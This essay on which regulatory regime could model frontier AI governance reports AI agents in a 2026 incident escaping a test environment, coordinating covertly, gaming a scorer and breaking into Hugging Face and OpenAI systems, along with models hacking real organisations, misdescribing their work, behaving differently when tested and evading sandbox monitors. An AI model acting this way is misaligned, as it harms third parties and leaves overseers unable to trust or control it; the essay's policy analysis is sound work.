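# Which existing regulatory regime best models the governance of frontier AI systems?

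## Frontier AI, regulatory regimes, and what it means to borrow one

Frontier AI governance is the set of laws, institutions and company practices meant to keep the most capable artificial intelligence systems safe and their makers answerable. The field is young, and most people who propose rules for it start from rules that already exist for something else. Some start from nuclear material inspections, electricity price regulation, safety codes for boilers and bridges, or criminal law. A rival camp prefers the rules for aviation and medicines, under which nobody may sell a product until an authority has accepted evidence that it is safe. A template is an existing regime proposed as a model for governing AI. The choice of template determines who has duties, what officials examine, and whether they intervene before anything has gone wrong.

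### What the rules would cover

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from training rather than from instructions a programmer wrote line by line. During training, a computer runs very large amounts of data through the model and adjusts a long list of numbers, called the model weights, until the model's output improves. Anyone who has the weights can copy them like any other file and run the trained model on suitable hardware. Training compute is the total number of calculations, or operations, used in training. It is a good indicator of cost but a weaker indicator of ability. A developer can work out training compute from the chips used and how long they ran, before anyone knows what the finished model can do.

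Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, such as writing software, summarising a contract and answering a question about chemistry. The term is also used for highly capable models that could have abilities dangerous enough to severely threaten public safety. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) uses this second definition, following a 2023 paper by Anderljung and colleagues. The two definitions mostly cover the same models, but neither is workable in a statute as it stands, because "most capable" has no fixed threshold and regulators are usually still trying to find out whether a model is dangerous. Lawmakers therefore use proxies such as training compute or money spent.

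An AI agent is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks using software tools, with little human direction. While a plain chatbot only returns text, an agent can open files, write and run code, send requests to other computers, and choose its next step based on the results. One set of weights can run thousands of agents at once, each with its own task. Agents complicate any rule that regulates AI model by model, because the harm an agent can do also depends on the tools, permissions and network access someone has given it.

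### The five parts of a regime

Any regulatory regime specifies whom it binds, what it measures, whether it acts before or after harm occurs, who checks compliance, and what happens to those who break the rules.

The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in the US House in July 2026, shows how the parts of a regulatory regime fit together. According to *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026), the bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. Officials would measure how severe a threat a system poses. The bill would mostly operate before a catastrophe, since companies would have to keep the technical means to shut a model down and the Department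 of Homeland Security could order them to use it. The department would also check compliance using incident reports and records that companies would have to preserve, including model weights. Penalties would run to $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for ignoring a shutdown order.

The four main templates fill in the same parts very differently.

| Template | Who is bound | What is measured | Before or after harm | Who checks | Sanction |
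|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear safeguards | States that have accepted inspection by treaty | Quantities of nuclear material | Before | The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | Report to the UN Security Council |
| Public utility regulation | Businesses that others depend on and competition disciplines poorly | Price, access and quality of service | Before and throughout | A public commission | Orders, refunds, fines |
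| Engineering codes | Designers, builders and owners | Design and construction against a written standard | Before use, then at intervals | Qualified inspectors | Refusal or withdrawal of permission to operate |
| Criminal law | Persons and companies | Forbidden conduct or harm, and usually fault | After | Prosecutors and courts | Conviction, fines, prison |

Approval before release is the alternative to all four. It binds the maker of a product, who cannot sell it until a regulator has assessed the evidence for its safety and approved it.

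Most public argument about AI rules concerns the agency and the penalty, but it is harder to carry over what an existing regime measures. A nuclear safeguards inspector measures kilograms of material, and a boiler inspector measures pressure. For AI there are at least three candidate measures, each with a drawback. Training compute is fairly easy to count but only loosely tied to danger. Tests of what a model can do are more closely tied to danger but much harder to carry out well. Harm itself is often easy to recognize, but only after it has happened.

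### The argument by analogy

The case for a template nearly always has the same shape, whether or not its proponents spell it out:

1. The old regime works, and it works because the thing it governs has certain features.
2. Frontier AI has those features too.
3. So a regime of the same kind would work for frontier AI.

The opening premise makes two claims, and the causal one is much harder to support. Even if inspections did help limit the number of nuclear-armed states, we would want to see the same decades without them to separate their effect from that of alliances, expense or luck. Hatz records two warnings about this problem. Ord, who studied the wartime atomic bomb project, noted that history contains no direct counterfactuals. Zaidi and Dafoe, who studied attempts in the 1940s to bring the bomb under international control, noted that they had only one case to learn from and that the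 record may be biased.

A comparison between AI and an older regulated technology should rest on the features that make the old regime work, not on whether the likenesses outnumber the differences. One example is the proposal to control advanced chips as states control fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a nuclear chain reaction. On the usual account, those controls work because the material is physical, hard to produce and indispensable to a bomb. Sastry and colleagues, whose 2024 study Hatz discusses, argue that AI chips are similar in the ways that matter, because people can locate and count them and only a small number of firms make them. Regulators can't track data and algorithms in the same way. But Sastry and colleagues also concede that chips, which are not radioactive, are harder to detect, and that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel.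 Someone with a copy of the weights can skip the training run. The analogy therefore supports a narrower conclusion than its proponents sometimes draw. Control over chips could affect who trains the next frontier model, but would do much less to limit who runs copies of existing models.

Even if both premises hold, the conclusion is only probable, because AI may differ in some other way that makes the regime unsuitable. For example, AI may change too quickly for a rulebook that takes five years to revise. Critics can fairly reject a template because of such a difference, provided they say which part of the regime it would break. One of the most common objections to nuclear comparisons is that AI is a general-purpose technology with uses across the whole economy, while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military hardware. This is a strong objection to an arms-control treaty, which depends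 on distinguishing permitted systems from forbidden ones, but it has little bearing on a rule that developers must report accidents.

### Borrowing an institution, a mechanism or a lesson

The more of a regulatory regime one borrows, the more closely AI must resemble what that regime regulates. The most ambitious option is to copy a whole institution. In 2023, three leaders of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, suggested an international body for AI similar to the IAEA. Such a proposal borrows all five parts of the regime, so AI must resemble nuclear technology in every respect that any of those parts depends on.

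Borrowing a single mechanism requires less than borrowing a whole regime. Nuclear power and aviation both have systems for reporting and investigating accidents and near misses, and several scholars want one for AI. Others would borrow nuclear law's practice of channelling liability, which makes the operator of a plant liable for an accident and requires it to carry insurance. An incident-reporting rule can work without treaties or international inspectors, but it needs someone who can recognise an incident, a duty on that person to report it, and an official who can use the reports.

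Drawing a lesson from another regime requires the least similarity between the two technologies, and the lesson can come from a failure. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international organisation would have controlled the raw materials for nuclear energy and held a monopoly on dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected it. Boudreaux and colleagues, in another study that Hatz covers, conclude that Moscow saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and they warn that rivals will not find an AI agreement fair if it locks in one country's lead. That warning applies even if AI does not resemble uranium, because governments still resent a rival's permanent advantage.

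Many arguments about AI governance go wrong because the two sides are talking about borrowing different amounts from an existing regime. Showing that no agency could inspect AI models as the IAEA inspects enrichment plants does not refute the case for incident reports, and a sound lesson drawn from 1946 is not by itself a reason to found an agency.

### What scholars have done with the nuclear analogy

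The nuclear comparison has by far the best literature review, by Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University. Hatz searched two large academic databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language articles, preprints, reports and policy briefs, using search terms that paired artificial intelligence with the nuclear domain. She included works that mainly addressed AI risks or governance and drew explicitly on nuclear history, theory or institutions to do so. She excluded works that mentioned the analogy without engaging properly with a nuclear case, made no recommendations, or only proposed extending existing treaties to particular uses of AI, such as AI-enabled weapons. She then added works from the reference lists of those she had selected, for a total of 43.

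The studies fall into four problem areas. One group examines the first years of nuclear technology, from the discovery of fission in 1938 to the failed control plans of the late 1940s, to learn how societies cope with a transformative technology when it is new. How well secrecy works is disputed. The physicist Leó Szilárd tried to persuade colleagues to keep their fission results quiet, with limited or ambiguous success, and Soviet spies later got into the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the bomb. Ord concludes that AI developers should not assume secrecy will keep rivals well behind and put off safety work until just before they reach very powerful AI. He argues that key ideas would leak, leaving the leader little time to spare.

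Another group of authors writes about international security. They mostly deny that competition in AI as a whole is an arms race, since AI is much more than a weapon, but they borrow heavily from deterrence theory. The best-known example is a 2025 proposal by Hendrycks and colleagues, which adapts mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither of two nuclear powers will attack if both would be ruined. In their version, each power could sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, and knowing this would deter rivals from trying.

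Papers on international institutions and agreements often consider the IAEA as a model for AI governance, and they criticize the comparison heavily. Common objections are that software is harder to monitor than nuclear material, that AI changes faster than institutions do, that private firms play a leading role, and that there has been no shared shock comparable to Hiroshima. Many papers recommend combining functions from several bodies instead of copying one.

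Domestic safety regulation is the newest area, and Hatz reads it as quite optimistic. Writers in this area compare AI with nuclear power stations more than with nuclear bombs, and often also with civil aviation, medicines and finance. They take from nuclear safety the principle that a developer should have to show that certain risks are below a preset threshold. They also tend to favour a single outside regulator with technical expertise.

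Hatz's central finding is that the nuclear comparison is useful even without a close resemblance between the two fields. It provides a vocabulary for describing strategic rivalry, which helps even when the point is that AI rivalry differs. It also provides warnings, including that a policy that succeeded for nuclear technology would fail for AI. Finally, it makes bold ideas possible to discuss, because statesmen once seriously considered handing the most dangerous technology of their day to an international body.

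The finding answers critics who dismiss the nuclear comparison merely by listing differences, but it is much less help in choosing a template. All three uses are ways of thinking, closer to a lesson than to an institution, and Hatz says that transferring a policy directly would require more similarity than they do. Hatz selected works that draw on the nuclear domain for advice about AI, so the sample leans towards people who already found the comparison worth making. The review is good evidence of how scholars use the analogy, but 43 papers of advice cannot show whether rules built on it would work. Earlier studies tended to look to the 1940s and later ones to treaties and inspectorates, and Hatz worries that AI may change faster than scholars can settle on the right comparison.

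### The July 2026 incident

Arguments about regulatory templates for frontier AI relied on imagined cases until July 2026. That month, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their test environment and intruded on the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for public use. No human had directed them to do it.

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the trouble began earlier, when agents in training runs during May and June found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another. The company had not enabled either in many of the training environments. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. On 4 July the agents' activity knocked out an internal software service. Security staff repaired the service, incidentally wiping the agents' message board, and the company resumed its tests. The leaders of the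 response did not know that the board existed or what it meant.

The test at the centre of the incident measured how well models can attack software. OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards to see the full extent of their ability. The test had 898 tasks. No OpenAI model had ever correctly answered 198 of them, and some of those were impossible. Agents stuck on such tasks set up a new message board and started looking for ways to cheat. The main source on the scale of what followed is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), an outside inquiry by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

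Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce correct answers without solving the tasks, but they believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained them. METR concluded that they went into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) had said more simply that they wanted the test solutions. Either way the effort was wasted, because OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained. The agents' reasoning text shows that some of them recognised the intrusion as outside their task and went ahead anyway. Others declined to take part. One stopped because the intrusion was outside its task, but resumed when another agent posted an approval that it had no authority to give.

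Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported unauthorised access to a limited set of internal datasets and to several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models and datasets. The agents also used a small number of accounts on other companies' services. They then attacked OpenAI's own network and had administrator control of a research cluster by 19 July.

Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, announced it on 16 July and informed law enforcement, still not knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July. The company linked the alarm to the intrusion the next day, told Hugging Face, and disclosed its part on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from the company's technical report that OpenAI missed, or failed to act on, several earlier signs. OpenAI concedes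 much of this. It had monitoring software that reads models' reasoning for signs of misconduct, but was not running it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach.

This account is fairly reliable on the agents' behaviour. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices, took no payment beyond free use of the company's models, and worked from about 1,300 full transcripts. However, they admit that the volume of material meant they had to hand much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. OpenAI also set the scope and could redact non-public information. One of the three, Greenblatt (2026), says in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they did not examine the effectiveness of the safeguards, the extent of the compromise, or the quality of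 OpenAI's own inquiry. A regulator would care most about those points, but the published record on them rests largely on OpenAI's own statements, with some corroboration from Hugging Face.

OpenAI locked away the weights of the research model that had done most of the damage, which it had never meant to release. It paused part of its training, kept its largest planned run on hold, and required monitoring for tests of its stronger models. Staff who receive the most severe alerts must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (Slabe, 2026) reports that Anthropic also found three intrusions it had not noticed when it reviewed its own tests, and that Meta made a comparable disclosure in August.

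Hugging Face did not sue and worked with OpenAI on the repairs, but a coalition of 15 states demanded records and tighter controls. Lieu and Moran had already introduced their bill in Congress, within two days of OpenAI's disclosure. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* states that the company "released" an experimental model, whereas OpenAI maintains that the model never left its research programme. The difference matters legally because many AI rules take effect only on release.

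California sued OpenAI on 16 November. Associated Press' *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, calls the company a public nuisance and wants a judge to order changes and take away the profits from practices he considers risky. Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026) reports that the complaint also alleges that OpenAI told his office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing, and then obstructed his inquiry. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

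### The rules in force in December 2026

Developers in the United States need no general licence for a frontier model. Federal oversight before release relies largely on voluntary testing, with export controls as a fallback. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on reporting serious AI incidents, but Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found that these arguably did not oblige OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach, mainly because most of the reportable categories require grave physical or financial harm. The European Union's AI Act goes further. Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to investigate developers and fine them up to 3% of yearly sales, and Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, relays a report that formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic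 could open in December or January. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies in these cases, since it exempts research. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* also points out that the relevant duties begin once a model is on the market, and that the model chiefly responsible in July was never put on the market.

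## What "non-deterministic" means for a regulator

Whichever law applies, the official enforcing it has to judge how an AI system will behave. Many people doubt that anyone can, often on the grounds that AI systems are non-deterministic, meaning that nobody can tell in advance how a system will respond from its design and the request it receives. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, makes this argument about agents, which it describes as "non-deterministic, goal-directed" and therefore harder to predict, verify or contain. "Non-deterministic" covers at least five different things, and some are much worse for a regulator than others.

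### Five meanings of the word

The most familiar source of non-determinism is random sampling. A language model builds its answer from tokens, which are words or parts of words. It calculates a probability for each possible next token, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities. If the model gives "March" a probability of 60% and "April" 40%, two people who ask the same question about a contract may get different dates. Engineers can remove this randomness by always taking the most likely token. They can also record the seed, the number that starts the random draws, and use it to repeat those draws exactly.

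Two runs can still diverge with sampling switched off, because computers round their results. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. A chip that serves many users at once may add the same numbers in a different order depending on how busy it is. If two tokens are nearly tied, a difference that small can change which one the model picks, and everything after it may change too. Engineers can largely eliminate these differences by fixing the order of operations, though this usually slows the system somewhat. A regulator who wanted to replay an incident could reasonably require both fixes, but replaying an agent's work also takes a record of everything that websites and other programs sent back to it.

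Sensitivity to wording is harder to deal with. A perfectly repeatable model can still respond very differently to two nearly identical requests, and attackers exploit this by rewording a refused request until some version works. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers could bypass safeguards about half the time within ten attempts. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, that chance would be just under 7%, so a tester who tried each attack once would see safeguards hold 93% of the time. The success rate of prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads, fell during 2025, but developers can't remove the problem entirely because nobody can check every possible wording.

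Training also produces abilities and dispositions that nobody specified. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, saw an example during a hacking test that had accidentally been made impossible to solve. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into the institute's own testing infrastructure, which set off a security alert but did no damage. More training can make such behaviour rarer, but developers cannot certify that they have removed all of it, because they have no complete list of what training has put into a model.

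Finally, a model may behave differently when it recognises a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment designed to tempt it into cheating, and it cheated in 34% of runs. Adding a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the rate to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line cut the rate only from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls the result tentative. Developers can make tests more realistic and train models to behave consistently, but they can't guarantee that a model is unable to tell a test from real use.

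### Random but predictable

Randomness alone does not prevent regulation. Physicists cannot predict when a particular radioactive atom will decay, but they can predict the behaviour of a large number of atoms very accurately. If a sample averages a million decays a second, the count in any one second will usually fall within about 1,000 of that, or 0.1%, because the typical fluctuation is the square root of the expected count. Insurers can likewise set sensible premiums without knowing which drivers will crash next year. Nuclear inspectors can tolerate measurement error in their material accounts because they know roughly how large it is. People are unpredictable too, and the law still governs them, partly through the threat of punishment.

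In these cases someone knows how often things go wrong, and last year's rate is a decent guide to next year's. With frontier AI, however, the distribution of failures (how often they occur, in what circumstances and how severe they are) is unknown and can shift.

If a medical model gave a wrong dose in one answer in 10,000, purely at random, a hospital could work out how many errors to expect and pay for a second check. If a deterministic model gave the right dose for every tested request but the wrong one whenever a nurse used a certain abbreviation that had not been tested, the hospital would have no idea how many patients it would harm. Making models deterministic would therefore help investigators a good deal, but a regulator still would not know how safe the models are.

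### How much a clean test record proves

Suppose a developer runs *n* tests and finds no failures. Let *p* be the true failure rate. Each test passes with probability 1 − *p*, so if the tests are independent, the probability that all of them pass is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean record would be a one-in-twenty event:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

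*p* ≈ 3/*n*

With 3,000 clean tests, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. For a system that handles 10 million tasks a day, this means the tests can't rule out 10,000 failures a day at the usual level of confidence, though the true rate may be far lower, or even zero. Lowering the bound to one failure a day would take 30 million clean tests. Supporting the aviation industry's target of about one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours would take some three billion clean hours. A single test of an agent can take hours, so testing on this scale is impractical for most purposes.

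Even the modest 0.1% figure assumes that the tests are independent, that they resemble real use, and that the system stays the same afterwards. All three assumptions are doubtful for frontier AI.

### Tests that fail together

Test suites often contain many versions of the same few situations. Suppose the 3,000 tests consist of 30 scenarios with 100 variations each, and results within a scenario have a correlation of 0.5. A standard correction from survey statistics divides 3,000 by 1 + (99 × 0.5), or 50.5, which leaves the equivalent of about 59 independent tests. The upper bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.1% to roughly 5%, or half a million failures a day in the same example.

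Failures cluster outside the test suite as well. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All four happened in tests built by the same outside partner, with instructions that wrongly said the setting was a simulation without internet access. The agents in the Hugging Face intrusion also influenced one another, so treating all 1,200 as independent trials would badly understate the chance of many failing at once.

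The tests should also be independent of the model being tested, which is getting harder to arrange. IAPS's policy brief *Evaluation Awareness* points out that Anthropic used Opus 4.6, and OpenAI used GPT-5.3-Codex, to help debug the infrastructure for each model's own evaluations. A model with aims its developers did not intend could sabotage the tools meant to reveal those aims. The brief presents this as a risk and does not report any case of it.

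### Tests that do not resemble use

The failure rates that developers and governments measured in 2026 vary widely with the situation. One of the highest comes from a UK AISI test of Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes. The task was to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the model ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, or 21%, the model acted outside the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. With only 43 runs, sampling error alone means the true rate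 could be anywhere from about 11% to 35%.

After finding the four incidents at its testing partner, Anthropic scanned about 481 million of its own transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking, and found no others as serious. That is a rate of about one in 120 million. Neither that number nor 21% is the failure rate of Claude. Most of the transcripts gave the model no opportunity to break into anything, while AISI's test gave it a hacking task, an open internet connection and weaker safeguards than the public gets. The failure rate a regulator receives will therefore depend on which tasks were chosen.

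Evaluation awareness makes this worse, because even a test that copies real use in every other respect may get different behaviour. The published measurements count different things:

| Model and test | What the testers counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5.2, a UK AISI test before release | Runs in which the model considered whether it was in an evaluation | 96% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's automated behavioural audit | Transcripts in which awareness of a test shaped a real choice | 43% |
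| Claude Opus 5.5, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5, same audit | Same | 36%, 35% and 32% |

The 96% comes from AISI's December 2026 research on monitoring, and 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, covers the results in some detail. The figure counts any run in which the possibility of a test came up, whether or not this changed the model's behavior. The reasoning from Google's Gemini 4 Argon was more explicit, stating that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought, the text a model produces while working through a task.

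Anthropic's 43% is a more demanding measure. As *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains, an investigator reviews each transcript with interpretability tools, which translate a model's internal activity into something readable. A judge model then scores the evidence from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the model's awareness of the test is connected to a concrete choice it made. This method can detect awareness the model never states. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of awareness's effect on behaviour. A model that became more careful in 43% of audits would pose a very different problem from one that became more reckless.

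Awareness of being tested can make a model behave better or worse. In peralice's experiment, mentioning a benchmark made Fable 5.2 cheat less. In the AISI incident, the idea that everything was simulated seems to have made the behaviour worse. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) reran the test in simulated copies and found that Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the exercise. Mythos 5 also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. The paper reports similar results in models from other companies and advises testers to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model reasons that the setting is fake.

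A failed test is still good evidence of a problem, but a passed test may only show how the model behaves when it suspects it is being tested. If the model recognised 96% of the 3,000 clean tests and would never fail a test it recognised, only the remaining 120 tell us anything about its behaviour elsewhere. The upper bound on its failure rate then rises from 0.1% to 3/120, or 2.5%, and the possible failures rise from 10,000 to 250,000 a day. This is a worst case, since AISI counted runs in which the model merely considered that it might be in a test, but nobody can say how far the real figure is from it without measuring how much suspicion changes the model's behaviour.

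Newer models' better results are open to the same doubt. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in this kind of test because of improved training or because they recognised the evaluation. In a benchmark that peralice's group was building, Fable 5.2's cheating rate was close to zero in almost every environment and averaged about 10% overall, against about 30% for Opus 5.5. But in some of the runs that looked honest, Fable 5.2 had misdescribed its own solution. It also exploited flaws in an ordinary programming task that nobody had designed as a trap. Peralice tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 lies and exploits weak scoring about as often as Opus 5.5 does.

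Rost (2026) argues in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* that making companies disclose more will not solve the problem. The paper compares six governance arrangements, from sentencing software in American courts to the voluntary commitments of AI companies. Trade secrecy hides how the sentencing software works, and a court could fix that by ordering disclosure. But a frontier system, Rost argues, can game its own evaluation, and even full access to its weights and training logs is not enough to determine how it will behave. Rost made all the ratings alone and admits that the frontier cases may look worse simply because their institutions are weaker. The conclusion also seems a little too strong, because Anthropic's audit found its evidence of awareness by looking inside the model. An official with that kind of access would know to discount a clean result, which is useful even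 if it doesn't reveal the true failure rate.

### A system that keeps changing

A test result describes the version the developer tested. Anthropic alone released three new versions of its leading models between 1 September and 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, a published account of the model's test results, shows that a new version can be safer in one respect and less safe in another. Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 5 in long conversations about biological weapons and worse in those about surveillance and influence operations. When tested as an agent without the extra safeguards Anthropic applies in public products, it refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

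The same weights can also reach the public in more than one form. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are one underlying model with different safeguards. A test of misuse on one therefore does not carry over to the other. Customers change the system again when they connect it to their own tools and data.

Developers acknowledge that past results may not hold. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that abilities and dispositions might change suddenly as models grow, and that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the recent incidents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes's *Review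 of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) gave METR's best guess that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, so the finding may not hold for the next model. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, so the review is a weaker check than a regulator would want.

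### The case for testing and monitoring anyway

Many people who work on AI safety would answer that this sets the bar too high. Society often accepts products with uncertain failure rates if someone tests them sensibly, monitors them after release and fixes what goes wrong. If a model produces 10,000 badly formatted spreadsheets a day, users will complain and the developer can correct it. The right comparison may also be with people, who make mistakes in the same work.

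Monitoring after release also has a statistical advantage, because it observes actual use. At 10 million tasks a day, a failure that occurs once in a million tasks will happen about ten times on the first day. A monitor that catches half of them would flag about five, whereas 3,000 tests before release would almost certainly have missed the problem. Developers can also combine safeguards. If three safeguards each miss 10% of failures and fail independently, together they would miss 0.1%. The *International AI Safety Report* favours this approach, with safeguards in training, at deployment and in monitoring afterwards.

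The best support for this view is UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which summarises research that included interviews with 25 experts in companies, government, universities and non-profits. It concludes that existing oversight methods largely work well for today's systems, but identifies more than twenty ways they could degrade. The experts disagreed over whether watching a model's actions would be enough to prevent harm.

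By December the institute was more pessimistic. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) finds that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected. In one experiment, the researchers told models to escape from a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but could not read their reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's escape attempts succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The researchers used a pre-release version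 with its safeguards off and instructed it to escape, so the result measures ability and is little evidence of how often a model would try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps.

Reading a model's reasoning gives a monitor more information, but less than it used to. Without writing out any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, up from a previous best of about six minutes. A model that can solve longer problems this way could also plan more without a monitor seeing it. OpenAI has also found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor is watching. UK AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially against misbehaviour that is hard to hide or that takes long reasoning to carry out, but it sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.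 Its *Technical primer* (2026) adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their limits are poorly understood.

The case for testing and monitoring is therefore strong where failures are visible, individually minor and reversible, as they probably are in most uses of AI. It is much weaker where the first failure does irreparable damage, because monitoring that relies on incidents can lead to a fix only after one has happened. Monitoring also depends on people finding incidents promptly. One of Anthropic's four intrusions took place in January 2026, but the company's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed it. Staff found it in August while assembling records to share with METR.

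## Nuclear safeguards: counting a dangerous material

Nuclear inspectors check whether a country's plutonium is still where it should be, because they cannot know what the government will decide to do with it. This approach appeals to people who doubt that tests can show how a frontier model will act, since officials may still be able to count what a developer needs to build one.

### Safeguards, safety and security

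Safeguards are the measures the IAEA uses to check that states have not diverted nuclear material to weapons. Nuclear safety is a separate field that aims to prevent accidents. Nuclear security deals with theft and sabotage, including by a plant's own staff. The Nautilus Institute's *Strengthening Nuclear Security System Against Insider Theft of Nuclear Material* covers the threat from staff.

Security officers can work with the government to catch a thief, but safeguards inspectors must consider that the government itself may be taking the material and that the plant's managers and record-keepers may be helping to hide it.

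AI governance has all three problems. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face was a safety failure, and the theft of a company's model weights would be a security failure. A government that secretly trained a kind of model it had promised not to train would be committing the kind of violation that safeguards are designed to detect.

### From declaration to report

States that join the Non-Proliferation Treaty without nuclear weapons must accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The IAEA's *Nuclear Material Accounting Handbook* describes the bookkeeping, which inspectors then check on site:

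1. **Declaration.** The state sends the IAEA a list of all its nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which its agreement takes effect. It also describes the design of each facility.
2. **Inventory.** The state and the IAEA divide facilities into material balance areas, zones in which the operator can measure everything that enters, leaves or stays. The state reports changes monthly. At agreed intervals the operator takes stock of everything present, and the state sends in the results within 30 days.
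3. **Measurement.** Operators count solid items such as fuel assemblies. They weigh powders and liquids and analyse samples of them.
4. **Seals and cameras.** The IAEA watches material between visits. NTI's *Treaty Verification* gives the examples of cameras in spent fuel stores and seals on reactor components. A seal doesn't keep anyone out, but it shows whether someone has been in.
5. **Inspection.** Inspectors compare the plant's records with the state's reports and take their own measurements from a random sample. They also check that the building matches the declared design.
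6. **Evaluation.** Analysts work out whether measurement error could explain any gaps, and compare the state's account with satellite images, trade data and other sources.
7. **Report.** The IAEA publishes its overall findings every year. If a state has broken its agreement, the agency's Board of Governors can refer the case to the UN Security Council, a step that the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) covers in its most recent instance.

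In 2025 the IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). The agency aims to deter diversion by making early detection likely. These measures don't physically prevent a state from taking its own material, and the agency acknowledges that it can't offer absolute assurance.

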